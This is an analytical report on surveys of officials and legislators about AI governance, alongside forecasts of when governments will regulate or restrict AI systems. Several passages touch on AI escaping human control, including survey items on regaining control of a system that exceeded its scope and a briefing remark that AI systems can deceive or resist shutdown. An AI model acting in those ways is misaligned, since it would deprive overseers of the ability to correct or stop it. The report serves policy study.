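The few surveys of officials and legislators are mostly small, but they repeatedly find that respondents doubt their institutions know enough about AI. Many also admit that they don't know enough themselves.

The most detailed evidence comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of 111 American national security practitioners, who answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations through professional networks and also approached people whom participants suggested (snowball sampling). The think tank offered $150 for completing the survey, and about a third of those invited did so.

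### Who the practitioners are

The group includes former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. Of the 87% with government service, almost half had worked in the Defense Department, a third in the Executive Office of the President and 17% in Congress. Their median service was ten years. But the 87% includes both current and former officials, and the former officials may be describing their agencies as they were some years ago.

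The respondents are also unusually involved with AI, with 85% working on its risks and opportunities in their jobs. The researchers acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important issue. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The think tank says its supporters don't determine its conclusions, but a funder's reputation can still affect who accepts an invitation.

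Inviting more people through the same networks would mostly bring in more of the same kind of person, so the sample's size can't have kept the group from being overly biased in either direction, as the report's foreword suggests it did. The answers are better evidence that recruitment didn't fill the sample with people who want to stop AI. Most respondents put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1%. On the trade-off between speed and safety, 38% chose a balance, 32% leaned toward safety and 29% toward speed.

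### Noticing a danger and acting on it

When the survey asked whether reliable warning signs would come before an "AGI-like" system, 39% were confident and 39% were skeptical. Only 5% were very confident. The question was about signs that human-level AI is coming, not signs that an AI system is about to escape human control. Someone who watches AI test scores climb every month might be confident of seeing the first kind of sign but have no idea whether the second kind would appear.

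The practitioners' view that no process exists for turning a warning into a decision is the survey's most worrying result about government, but also one of the least well documented. It comes from optional written answers, which the researchers sorted with the help of AI language models and then read in full. Their summary presents the view as shared, but the detailed findings suggest that a fairly small group raised it, and the researchers give no count.

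The two written answers quoted on this point also don't describe an official who gets a warning and has nobody to take it to. One respondent complained about a lack of rules for using AI ("little to no legal frameworks or guidelines for use"), and another predicted that rapid deployment would keep taking priority over safety.

Other answers, which the researchers did count, give the view some indirect support. When respondents picked the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose speed of response, 48% legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38% coordination between government and companies. Many were probably thinking of hostile states or terrorists, since 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats. A government too slow to answer a Chinese cyberattack might also be too slow to deal with an AI system that nobody controls, but the researchers didn't ask about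 that directly.

Two optional sections came closer to measuring confidence in government. Among the 42 people who answered the one on cybersecurity, none was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope, and 28% were somewhat confident. The largest group, 48%, thought it would depend entirely on how people had built and deployed the system. Another 42 people answered the section on nuclear weapons, which measured confidence in government directly, but only for one narrow task. Almost none of them thought the US government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems.

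### Depending on the companies

In their written answers, the practitioners said the government hasn't hired enough people who understand AI to test AI systems properly itself. They said officials therefore have to rely on what companies tell them, which lets companies steer policy toward their own profits. One respondent saw "no independent capacity for evaluation". Another thought policymakers were badly placed to tell hype from technical reality.

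A government in that position could err in either direction. Some respondents thought officials badly underestimate how fast AI is improving, and one wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Another thought leaders overestimate what AI can do now and underestimate how hard it is to build into military equipment. A third complained that leaders had focused too much on the risks. Without its own tests, the government has trouble telling which of them is right.

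Congress has a similar problem. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* explains that legislators had their own Office of Technology Assessment until Congress abolished it in the 1990s, and that lobbyists, companies and outside groups now advise them instead. Congress could rebuild the office, expand similar work at the Government Accountability Office, or pay for more committee staff. A government could largely fix this weakness by itself, unlike rivalry with China.

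Some of the practitioners' complaints are more about buying AI than controlling it. In roughly a quarter of the written answers on what holds back the military's use of AI, practitioners blamed slow and outdated purchasing. Others blamed a culture with almost no tolerance for failed programs. An agency that takes years to buy software may also take years to write a rule. But fear of failure could make an agency stricter about safety, so these answers are weaker evidence about how governments will handle AI risk than they first appear.

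Respondents also rated several safeguards against catastrophic AI risks. Testing and evaluating models ranked highest, with 79% confident in its effectiveness, and international coordination ranked lowest, with 44%. (Elsewhere the researchers put the figure for testing at 74%, perhaps because they treated "unsure" answers differently, but international coordination comes last either way.) Many of the practitioners surveyed, however, said the government can't test and evaluate models without help from the companies.

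Despite their low opinion of international coordination, 61% of respondents said the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10% said it should not. Some of those with reservations doubted that countries could enforce such agreements. Others may have rated coordination low because, for example, they thought a treaty wouldn't prevent an accident inside a single laboratory.

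### Figures that changed in the retelling

Several of the survey's results sounded more dramatic in the think tank's publicity than in the full report. The table compares the full report with the press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), and with remarks from the launch event that appear in Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

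| Public claim | Result in the full report | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| 33% expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years (press release) | The median respondent gave this a 33% probability | Question put to all 111 |
| Respondents are "very confident" that this will happen (launch event) | The same median, with the middle half of answers running from 15% to 75% | Question put to all 111 |
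| 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above their own limit (press release) | 45% put it above their limit and 16% in the same range | 56 people |
| 93% favored mandatory regulations for AI's cybersecurity risks (press release) | 93% favored some kind of standard, and 26% chose mandatory federal rules across all sectors | 42 people |
| 70% said AI already makes biological weapons a greater risk (launch event) | 33% said it already does, and 37% that it will within two to three years | 25 people |

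Half of the respondents gave the event a probability of 33% or less, and about a quarter gave 75% or more, so between a quarter and a half thought it more likely than not. The press release's claim that a third expected the event could be correct, but it doesn't follow from the median of 33%.

The 61% is 34 of the 56 respondents who gave a definite answer both on how likely AI is to kill more than 10 million people by 2050 and on how much of that risk society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. The other 55 didn't give both answers, and many were too uncertain to set a limit. If all 55 would have put the risk below their limit, the true share would be 31%. If all would have put it at or above their limit, the share would be 80%.

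Nine of the 34 put the risk in the same range as their limit. The ranges are wide, so someone who thinks the risk is 2% and would accept 4% appears to count as being "at" the limit. Without those nine, the share falls to 45%.

Only 11 of the 42 people in the cybersecurity section chose mandatory federal rules for every sector. Most of the others preferred rules for particular sectors, or a mixture of those with basic federal standards. They may have wanted some of these rules to be mandatory too, so counting only the first group (26%) probably underestimates support for mandatory rules, while including the others (93%) may overestimate it. The question measured what regulation people wanted, not their confidence in the government.

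The survey closed before the AI incidents of summer 2026 came to light. Tkeshelashvili is sure that they would have influenced the results.

### Local officials and state legislators

A better sample exists for local officials, who have less power. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of random samples of elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. In spring 2022, 524 officials answered, and another 504 answered a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

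The share of officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, while among Democrats it rose from 75% to 84%. Officials' expectations about how AI would affect jobs, surveillance, democracy and other areas between 2025 and 2050 hardly changed. But the share who thought its overall effect by 2100 would be negative rose from 35% to 55%, which suggests that general concern about AI grew more than concern about any particular effect.

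About half of the officials (52%) disagreed that they would be adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their current position, and 30% agreed. Most also thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. Officials who don't expect to make decisions about AI have little reason to study it, which may partly explain the 52%.

Local officials may have to deal with the consequences of a dangerous model, even though they won't decide whether a company may train it. One practitioner in the national security survey thought the targets most at risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks were poorly funded operators of essential services, such as water, rural power and municipal systems. Many of these operators answer to local officials like those Hatz and colleagues surveyed.

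State legislators have more power over AI, but the survey data on them is much weaker. Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 of them in December 2021, and 129 offices took part, a response rate of about 2%. With so few replies, the researchers also studied how AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Legislators there often deferred to nonpartisan experts, particularly academics, on an issue where neither party had a settled position.

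A legislature can therefore get some of the knowledge its members lack from experts. This was easiest while AI was obscure. As lobbying became better coordinated and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones, the parties found it harder to cooperate. Expert advice may also be less useful in an emergency, when the experts disagree and there is no time for hearings.

A more recent poll found Ohio's legislators split over whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that 73% of Democrats wanted federal regulation and 7% preferred state regulation, compared with 28% and 40% of Republicans. About a quarter of the Republicans and a fifth of the Democrats were undecided. Only 40 legislators answered. The percentages fit 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, in which case the 7% would be one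 person.

### Westminster and Washington

YouGov surveyed 108 British members of Parliament in May 2023, soon after the government had decided to leave AI to existing regulators. UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023) reports that only 6% thought those regulators had the necessary skills or expertise. According to Verdict, 69% lacked confidence in the regulators, and doubt was common in both main parties. Such agreement is unusual on a question about government, since people tend to trust it more when their own side is in power.

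Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), from the AI policy group that commissioned the poll, reports that only 23% of the MPs felt they understood AI's implications for citizens and society. So at least 46% lacked confidence in the regulators and also didn't feel they understood those implications. Their doubts about the regulators could still be right, since an MP can know that a regulator has hardly any engineers without being able to explain a neural network. But some may have assumed that the regulators would find the subject as baffling as they did.

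There doesn't appear to be a comparable published poll of the European Parliament. This is a pity, because the European Union has the world's most comprehensive AI law and its legislators have had to think about enforcing it.

In Washington, pollsters have mostly surveyed congressional aides. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 86% of aides thought the government should regulate AI, but the only other answer offered seems to have been private industry. The 86% is a simple average of the results for Democratic aides (96%) and Republican aides (77%). The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) covers a survey in which 57% supported a "reasonable combination" of federal and state regulation. The word "reasonable" may have increased support.

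Far fewer aides expect Congress to pass a law. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that in April 2026, only 11% of senior staffers thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. By comparison, 48% expected the Farm Bill to pass and 94% expected the renewal of a major surveillance law. Despite three years of rapid progress in AI, aides were no more hopeful about legislation than in 2023, when Punchbowl News found that 13% expected Congress to regulate AI that year.

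These aides were right to doubt that AI regulation would pass in 2023, but they don't seem to be generally pessimistic. In the 2023 survey, 82% expected Congress to reauthorize the Federal Aviation Administration that year. Congress passed only short extensions and didn't complete the reauthorization until May 2024.

The 11% is the share of aides who thought a law likely, not the probability of one. If every aide had put the chance at 40%, none would have called it likely. "Federal AI framework" could also mean strict safety rules or a light law that overrides stricter state ones, and some aides who expected it to fail may have welcomed that. Lobbyists' expectations varied by measure. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass K Street* (2026), 21% of 173 lobbying leaders thought Congress was likely to pass AI standards, while 42% expected export controls on AI chips.

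### A campaign's account of its briefings

ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, has talked to more legislators about the danger than most pollsters have surveyed. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings the group held in the UK between September 2024 and February 2026. The group met parliamentarians in 126 of them and only their staff in the other 14. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample and members of the House of Lords 35%. The rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

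By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's statement. It says that leading scientists and company heads want the risk of extinction from AI treated as a global priority, and calls for Britain to introduce the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful systems. It doesn't call for a ban, so its backers haven't necessarily endorsed the group's main goal.

The supporters are also far from a random sample. Parliamentarians first chose whether to accept a meeting and then whether to back the statement, and García Martínez gives no figure for those who declined. After the first 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues, probably ones they expected to be sympathetic. About 6% of the roughly 1,700 members of the legislatures concerned had signed. The rest include people who disagreed with the statement and people who had never heard of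 it, and the campaign's records can't show how many there were of each.

Despite these problems, the account gives a useful example of insiders being too pessimistic about how their own institution would react to a warning about AI. When ControlAI first showed its statement to some MPs and staffers, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 of their colleagues then signed it. A few people's wrong guess doesn't prove much, however.

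The briefings also suggest why legislators know so little. Many have only two to five staff to cover every subject that comes before Parliament as well as their constituents' problems. García Martínez found that legislators were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs AI systems to deceive people or resist being shut down. One parliamentarian, who lacked power more than knowledge, interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

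García Martínez also quotes an American campaigner who tells worse stories. In one, from April 2025, the director of a congressional district office asked the campaigner for material to help explain what a data center is. The campaigner was arguing that AI safety groups should spend more on advocacy, and so had an incentive to pick the most alarming examples.

### Do insiders underrate their governments?

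Most people who work for a government are unaware of much of what it can do. The US Commerce Department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, but only 9% of the practitioners with government service, or about nine people, had worked in that department. Someone who spent a career at the Pentagon and thinks the government can't evaluate AI independently may not know what the center can do. British MPs expressed their low opinion of regulators' skills months before the government set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which also tests advanced models.

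But this capacity has limited value in an emergency if senior defense officials don't know about it. They may lose days finding out who in the government can examine a dangerous model, or call the company that made it instead.

Governments can also improvise. In June 2026, while the practitioners were still answering the survey, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. It could evidently act forcefully on AI, even if many insiders saw no settled process for doing so. But improvising depends on someone senior understanding and believing the warning, which is less likely in a government short of technical staff.

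Some insiders have an interest in finding gaps. Most of the national security practitioners work on AI, so when they say the government needs more AI expertise and testing, they are asking for more people like themselves. Appraise is an advocacy group for people who work in AI, and ControlAI needs legislators to seem uninformed but persuadable. Their claims could easily be true, but they would probably make them even if they were false.

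Admissions deserve more trust when they don't benefit the person making them. An MP gains little by telling a pollster that AI's implications are hard to understand, and a township supervisor gains little by admitting to feeling uninformed. The practitioners' doubts about international coordination don't obviously serve them either, since 28% listed diplomacy as an area of expertise.

People in other countries report the same shortage. The Welsh Parliament's *Report into the Role of Parliament in Shaping the Future*, published after a conference of legislatures, lists the main gaps that participants described. One is that members don't yet understand AI well enough to legislate on it. The conference was largely about parliaments' own use of AI, so participants weren't focused on catastrophic risks.

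Lack of expertise is therefore the best supported of the insiders' doubts, because people with different jobs and interests in several countries raised it. The claim that nobody could turn a warning into a decision rests on an unknown number of written answers from one American survey, but it would be fairly easy to check. An investigator could separately ask each relevant agency who would decide what to do if a company reported that it was losing control of a model, and see whether they all gave the same name.

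## Forecasts of what governments will do

Nobody can check an official's claim that the government couldn't cope with an AI emergency, because "cope" is undefined and the claim has no deadline. To turn it into a forecasting question, someone has to name an actor, an action and a date, and write a resolution criterion that settles borderline cases.

The Forecasting Initiative at the think tank RAND posed a narrow question, whether the US government would pass a law substantively regulating AI by 1 January 2026. To count, the law had to mention AI explicitly, create binding requirements, and do more than apply general technology rules to AI. Executive orders, new agency rules under existing laws and money for AI research didn't count. In its introduction to the question, RAND also excluded the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent,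 because it regulates content and not AI systems themselves. The crowd's final forecast was 1%, and no law qualified in time.

The crowd was right, but the question it answered was much narrower than whether the US government was coping with AI risk. A useless law from Congress would have changed the result if it contained binding rules, but a presidential order requiring strict safety tests for every large model would not have.

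### When will a government hold back an AI system?

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In the panel's ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

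The median expert gives a 75% chance of no restriction by 2028 and a 50% chance of none by 2030. If h is the chance of a restriction in each year between those dates, given none before, then 0.75 × (1 − h)² = 0.50, so h is about 18%. Over the next four years the chance of no restriction falls to 25%, so 0.50 × (1 − h)⁴ = 0.25 and h is about 16%. The medians therefore suggest a fairly steady yearly chance of restriction.

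But no single expert need hold that view. Here are three invented forecasters whose medians match the panel's exactly:

| Forecaster | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Ben | 2028 | 2034 | 2050 |
| Chen | 2029 | 2030 | 2034 |
| Median | 2028 | 2030 | 2034 |

Ana expects a restriction soon, with a 33% chance in the year after 2027 and 50% in the year after that. Ben puts the chance at about 7% a year until 2034 and lower afterwards. Neither of them forecasts a steady 16–18%. This matters for LEAP because its experts disagree a lot. In the panel's early surveys, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

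Forecasters who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to step in. They thought the first restriction might come from the European Union, under Article 93 of its AI Act, which was due to give it new powers in August 2026. Those who expected a later date thought governments wouldn't need to restrict dangerous models if companies held them back themselves. They also thought governments usually regulate how people use a product, and seldom whether a company may release it.

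Both groups could agree about the danger and disagree only about who will respond to it. A forecaster may give a low probability because she doubts governments or because she trusts Anthropic, and readers can't tell which from the number.

Under the exact wording, the US directive of 12 June 2026 came too late to count because Anthropic had already released the models. Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* reports, OpenAI gave only a small group of trusted partners access to its new GPT-5.6 models and delayed a wider release because the US government had asked it to, reportedly over cybersecurity. This time the government did affect an initial release, apparently on safety grounds, but by making a request that OpenAI accepted. The event to which the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 therefore happened in June 2026 if a request is enough, but not if a restriction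 needs legal force. The institute said it would watch whether events around GPT-5.6 met the criterion.

These two episodes could move the forecast in either direction. They show that American officials are willing to interfere with the most advanced models, which favors an early date. But officials who can get what they want by asking, or by acting after a release, may never impose the kind of restriction LEAP asked about.

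The same survey offers rough evidence that the experts expect governments to act before a disaster rather than after one. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying these figures gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The chance of a restriction is far higher, at 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

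The experts seem to expect a government to hold back a model before AI causes a major disaster. Multiplying group medians gives only approximate results, but the gap is wide enough that a fair amount of error would not close it. This expectation is more hopeful than the record on COVID-19, when most governments waited for harm that voters could see.

A restriction might still do little about the disasters the forecasters had in mind. They most often expected harm from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Delaying a new model could prevent some cyberattacks, but it wouldn't stop a power company from making a bad mistake with a model already on sale.

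### Would the US government build advanced AI itself?

A government could also try to control advanced AI by developing it itself. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe a workshop they ran for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, on how likely this is. The participants were six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, whose experience included the Defense Department, the CIA and a national laboratory.

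To make their question resolvable, the organizers defined advanced AI as a system that speeds up AI research tenfold, which they called AIR-10. In principle, one could test for it by giving some research teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the new system, then having judges compare the results without knowing which team was which. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop developing the system and acquired the finished model. The main question was how likely the first AIR-10 was to come from a government-led project, assuming that somebody in the United States develops it by the end of 2035.

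The three-hour workshop followed the IDEA protocol, which stands for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate":

1. A professional forecaster trained the participants in giving probabilities, and the organizers cleared up questions about the definitions.
2. Each participant made forecasts alone and wrote down reasons.
3. The participants saw one another's forecasts and reasons, under pseudonyms, and could revise their own.
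4. The organizers showed them how often the government had led comparable projects in the past.
5. A facilitator led a discussion of their disagreements.
6. The participants made final forecasts, and the organizers averaged them.

The protocol is a variant of the Delphi method, but it doesn't push a group toward consensus. The organizers thought that forcing people to agree on such a difficult question would make the answer look more certain than it was.

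The historical data in the fourth step covered 35 American innovations in five reference classes (sets of past cases that share some feature with the event in question).

| Reference class | Share led by the government | Feature shared with advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of US GDP | 78% | May cost more than a company can afford |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% | Hard to build, with an uncertain payoff |
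| Technologies with both helpful and harmful uses | 57% | Interests both companies and officials |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | Useful, and profitable, in many industries |
| Historically important AI systems | 23% | Belongs to the same field |

A forecast based on these shares depends heavily on the choice of comparison. It would start near 78% for someone who sees advanced AI as another Manhattan Project, but near 23% for someone who sees it as the next chatbot. A statistical tool that weighted all five classes equally produced 59%, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%.

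The participants settled on an average of 34%, well below that. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. Of the 34%, the most likely arrangement was a consortium of several laboratories under government leadership (14%), followed by a contract with one company (9%). The participants gave 4% each to a government laboratory and nationalization, and 3% to legally compelling a company. They gave a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control the project if the government led it.

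They were also unsure of these numbers. The organizers asked each of them for a range that would probably contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all the available information, and the ranges averaged 11% to 61%. Eight of the eleven said the historical data had led them to raise their forecasts slightly. Their positions relative to one another changed little over three hours of evidence and argument, and their first answers explained about 90% of the variation in their final ones.

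The participants' reasons are more useful than the 34% for judging how governments will handle AI risk. Four participants thought AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had put a plan in place. One thought officials might overlook such a system because "speeds up AI research" sounds less alarming than "helps make biological weapons". On the other hand, the most common reason for expecting a government project was competition with China, which might lead officials to take more risks with AI.

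The definition also excludes many forms of government control. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gives the example of a White House that gets a daily report on a company's training run and can halt it at any time. If the president never uses that power and the company keeps the model, the project isn't government-led. A minority shareholding wouldn't be enough either. In mid-2026 OpenAI was reportedly considering giving the US government a 5% stake, according to the Center for AI Safety, but that wouldn't let officials decide when to stop training.

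Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, thought a government project less likely. In 2025 its question list *Forecasting AI Futures* showed a 12% chance that the group behind the first AGI would be part of a government project. That condition seems easier to meet than the workshop's two, so the difference from the workshop's 34% probably has more to do with who was forecasting than with the definitions.

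### Laws, treaties and pauses

Live forecasts about AI regulation are mostly low, and they vary a lot with the wording. In late July 2026, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 21% for 2026, with 820 forecasters. A play-money market on Manifold copies Metaculus's result and spells out what counts. The requirement must apply to AI models because of their general abilities, so rules about medical chatbots, privacy or government purchasing wouldn't qualify. That market has stood at 37%, but with very few traders. On Polymarket, a real-money market, the chance of an AI safety bill becoming law by the end of the year was 9% in early June, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*

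| Event | Forecast | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| New US safety requirement, by law or executive order, in 2026 | 21% | Metaculus, July 2026 |
| US AI safety bill signed into law by the end of 2026 | 9% | Polymarket, June 2026, via ClearMarket |
| US mandates safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029 | 35% | Metaculus, August 2025 |
| US and China sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030 | 5% | Metaculus, June 2026 |
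| US and China are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030 | 16% | Metaculus, 2025 |
| US and China sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030 | 26% | Metaculus, 2025 |
| Enforced international moratorium on frontier AGI before 2034 | 23% | Manifold, very few traders |

Only one of the first two questions counts executive orders, which may explain much of the difference between their forecasts, since a president can issue an order without a majority in Congress. The forecasts also come from different months and different groups of forecasters. The 21% forecast was made after the directive on Anthropic's models, while the question was still open, so forecasters evidently didn't think the directive had settled it.

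The treaty forecasts range from 5% to 26%, though a newspaper would probably describe them all as forecasts of the same event. Countries can sign a treaty without ratifying it, so a question about whether they "sign" one should get a higher probability than a question about whether they "are party to" one. A treaty that monitors AI development is also much easier to agree on than one that limits AGI. Only a few dozen people answered the two questions about control or monitoring, so some of the gap may be noise. A campaigner could quote either the high figure to sound hopeful or the low one to sound alarmed without misreporting the forecasts.

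These questions are all about whether a government takes a step, however small its effect. A better measure would be how much difference the step makes. *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, a December 2026 post by Oscar, reports forecasts of this kind that the funder Macroscopic Ventures commissioned from the Swift Centre, a forecasting group. "TED-AI" means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasters estimated the chance that deliberate slowing would delay such AI by at least 1, 6, 12 and 24 months. They gave a 19% chance of a delay of a year or more, whether the US government imposed it or companies chose it.

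The eight forecasters disagreed about whether a government mandate would cause a much shorter delay, of one month. Four put the probability at 25–30% and four at 55–70%, so an average would reflect neither group's view. The lower group tended to think that TED-AI was very close, which would leave governments little time. Forecasters also expected US states to be more willing than the federal government to slow AI, but less able to cause a long delay.

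They disagreed most about whether a one-year delay would stretch to two. Their estimates of the chance ranged from 17% to 80%, largely because they disagreed about how fast China would catch up and whether it would agree to slow down too. They also thought that slowing a whole industry might take government action, which would be more likely after AI had caused a catastrophe.

Oscar warns against multiplying these probabilities by estimates of the chance of catastrophe with and without a slowdown. Governments are more likely to slow AI down when it looks dangerous, so futures without a slowdown are safer than average, and the calculation would overestimate the risk. Schubert's complaint about sleepwalk bias was similarly that pessimists forget how people react to danger, though in Oscar's argument the reaction depends on the danger being visible.

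### Older forecasts to look back on

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop on AI policy with about 20 forecasters and subject experts. The participants forecast how likely certain policies were and what effect they would have, using four scenarios for 2030 that differed in how suddenly AI advanced and how well companies and countries cooperated. They forecast that hardware policies would make a 17-point difference to the chance of more than ten developers being at the forefront of AI in 2030 (51% compared with 68%). Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the organizers advised readers not to treat the results as authoritative.

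The workshop's definition of a "moderate catastrophe" assumes part of the answer to how governments would respond. The organizers counted a disaster as one if it led a head of state, cabinet member or similarly senior official from one of five major powers to express concern in public. A disaster that every government ignored wouldn't count, so a forecast of how governments respond to a moderate catastrophe would leave out the possibility that they fail to notice it.

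The workshop also produced a detailed story of how the world might pause AI development. In it, OpenAI releases GPT-5 in mid-2025. The next year, terrorists use a similarly capable model to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal leads the United States to seek a treaty banning the largest training runs. China, at least five years behind, eventually agrees in return for access to computing hardware.

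The participants wrote this as one possible path, not as a prediction. The technical part came close, since OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but the political part now looks remote. The pause they described depended on China being five years behind, which it no longer is. The Center for AI Safety reports that by mid-2026 a Chinese company was announcing a tool that it said matched Anthropic's Mythos at cybersecurity tasks. Three years after the participants wrote their scenario, the Swift Centre's forecasters also named China's strength in AI as an obstacle.

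*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds this pattern in a better-known set of predictions, Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the future of AI written in 2021. Its technical predictions mostly held up, including those about chatbots, models that write notes to themselves and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024, but its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly didn't. Nardo argues that this is because people can often predict technical progress by extending a trend line, while politics has few trend lines to extend.

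Forecasts of American legislation have been unstable. In January 2025, only 25 Metaculus forecasters had weighed in, and they gave a 65% chance that the United States would pass a federal bill on AI regulation before 2026. By August the figure was 5%. RAND's similar question resolved as "no". The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so lower is better. A 65% forecast on RAND's question would have scored 0.42, worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by saying 50% to everything. The crowd's final forecast of 1% scored almost zero, but by then Congress had hardly any time left to pass a bill.

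Forecasters who misjudge AI progress can also misjudge what governments will do. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters underestimated it badly and that AI experts underestimated it too. LEAP draws on both groups. If AI keeps advancing faster than its panelists expect, dangerous models will arrive sooner, and 2030 may be too late a guess for the first restriction. Governments would also have less time to prepare, so an earlier restriction could easily be a worse one.

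AI models may soon make many of these forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test. The median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, compared with 2% from LEAP's experts on a similar question. The institute has also begun asking models for the chance of catastrophe under different policies. Researchers can ask a model about hundreds of possible laws, which would exhaust human forecasters. But for models, as for superforecasters, a good record on questions that resolve within months is weak evidence that they can forecast unprecedented events in 2050.

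### Could a later panel decide whether governments did well?

No resolution criterion for "handled AI risk reasonably" is likely to satisfy everyone. Forecasters could instead be asked to predict the verdict of a panel that decides later. LEAP has tried this with a different vague question, and the results show what can go wrong.

LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow progress. The institute first published these figures as the experts' probabilities for each scenario, which LEAP hadn't asked for.

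*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that a share of votes isn't a probability. A candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote may well have an 80% or 90% chance of winning. Similarly, an expert who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose slow progress should answer 30%, and so should one who thinks that result is only slightly more likely than not.

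The two numbers can coincide. Suppose an expert sees a 51% chance of progress so rapid that everyone will vote for the rapid scenario, and a 49% chance that nobody will. The average share of votes is 0.51 × 100% + 0.49 × 0%, or 51%, the same as the probability. But the most likely share is 100%, and an expert who took the question literally might answer 100%. Without knowing how each expert read the question, nobody can recover the probabilities.

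A member of the institute's research team, writing in a personal capacity, replied that predicting a panel's verdict makes it possible to reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer. The researcher also defended giving the results as probabilities, as long as they were described as the chances of a scenario being the best match. The institute nevertheless revised its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

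The critic had also complained that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress, including household robots that make coffee and AI that can do about half of day-long freelance programming jobs. Without a slower option, experts might have anchored on fast progress. The researcher answered that panelists who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already happened. Events have mostly supported the institute, since forecasters underestimated progress by a wide margin. But wording can still affect forecasts. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events.

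A well-designed panel could settle whether AI risk was "handled reasonably". Its designers could choose the members now and ask forecasters for the probability that, in 2035, at least two-thirds of the panel will say the US government handled AI risk reasonably. The forecast would be a true probability because the panel will either reach that threshold or not. The designers could also ask the panel separately whether officials noticed dangers, acted in time, chose suitable measures and enforced them, so that a single speech or scandal wouldn't determine the whole judgment.

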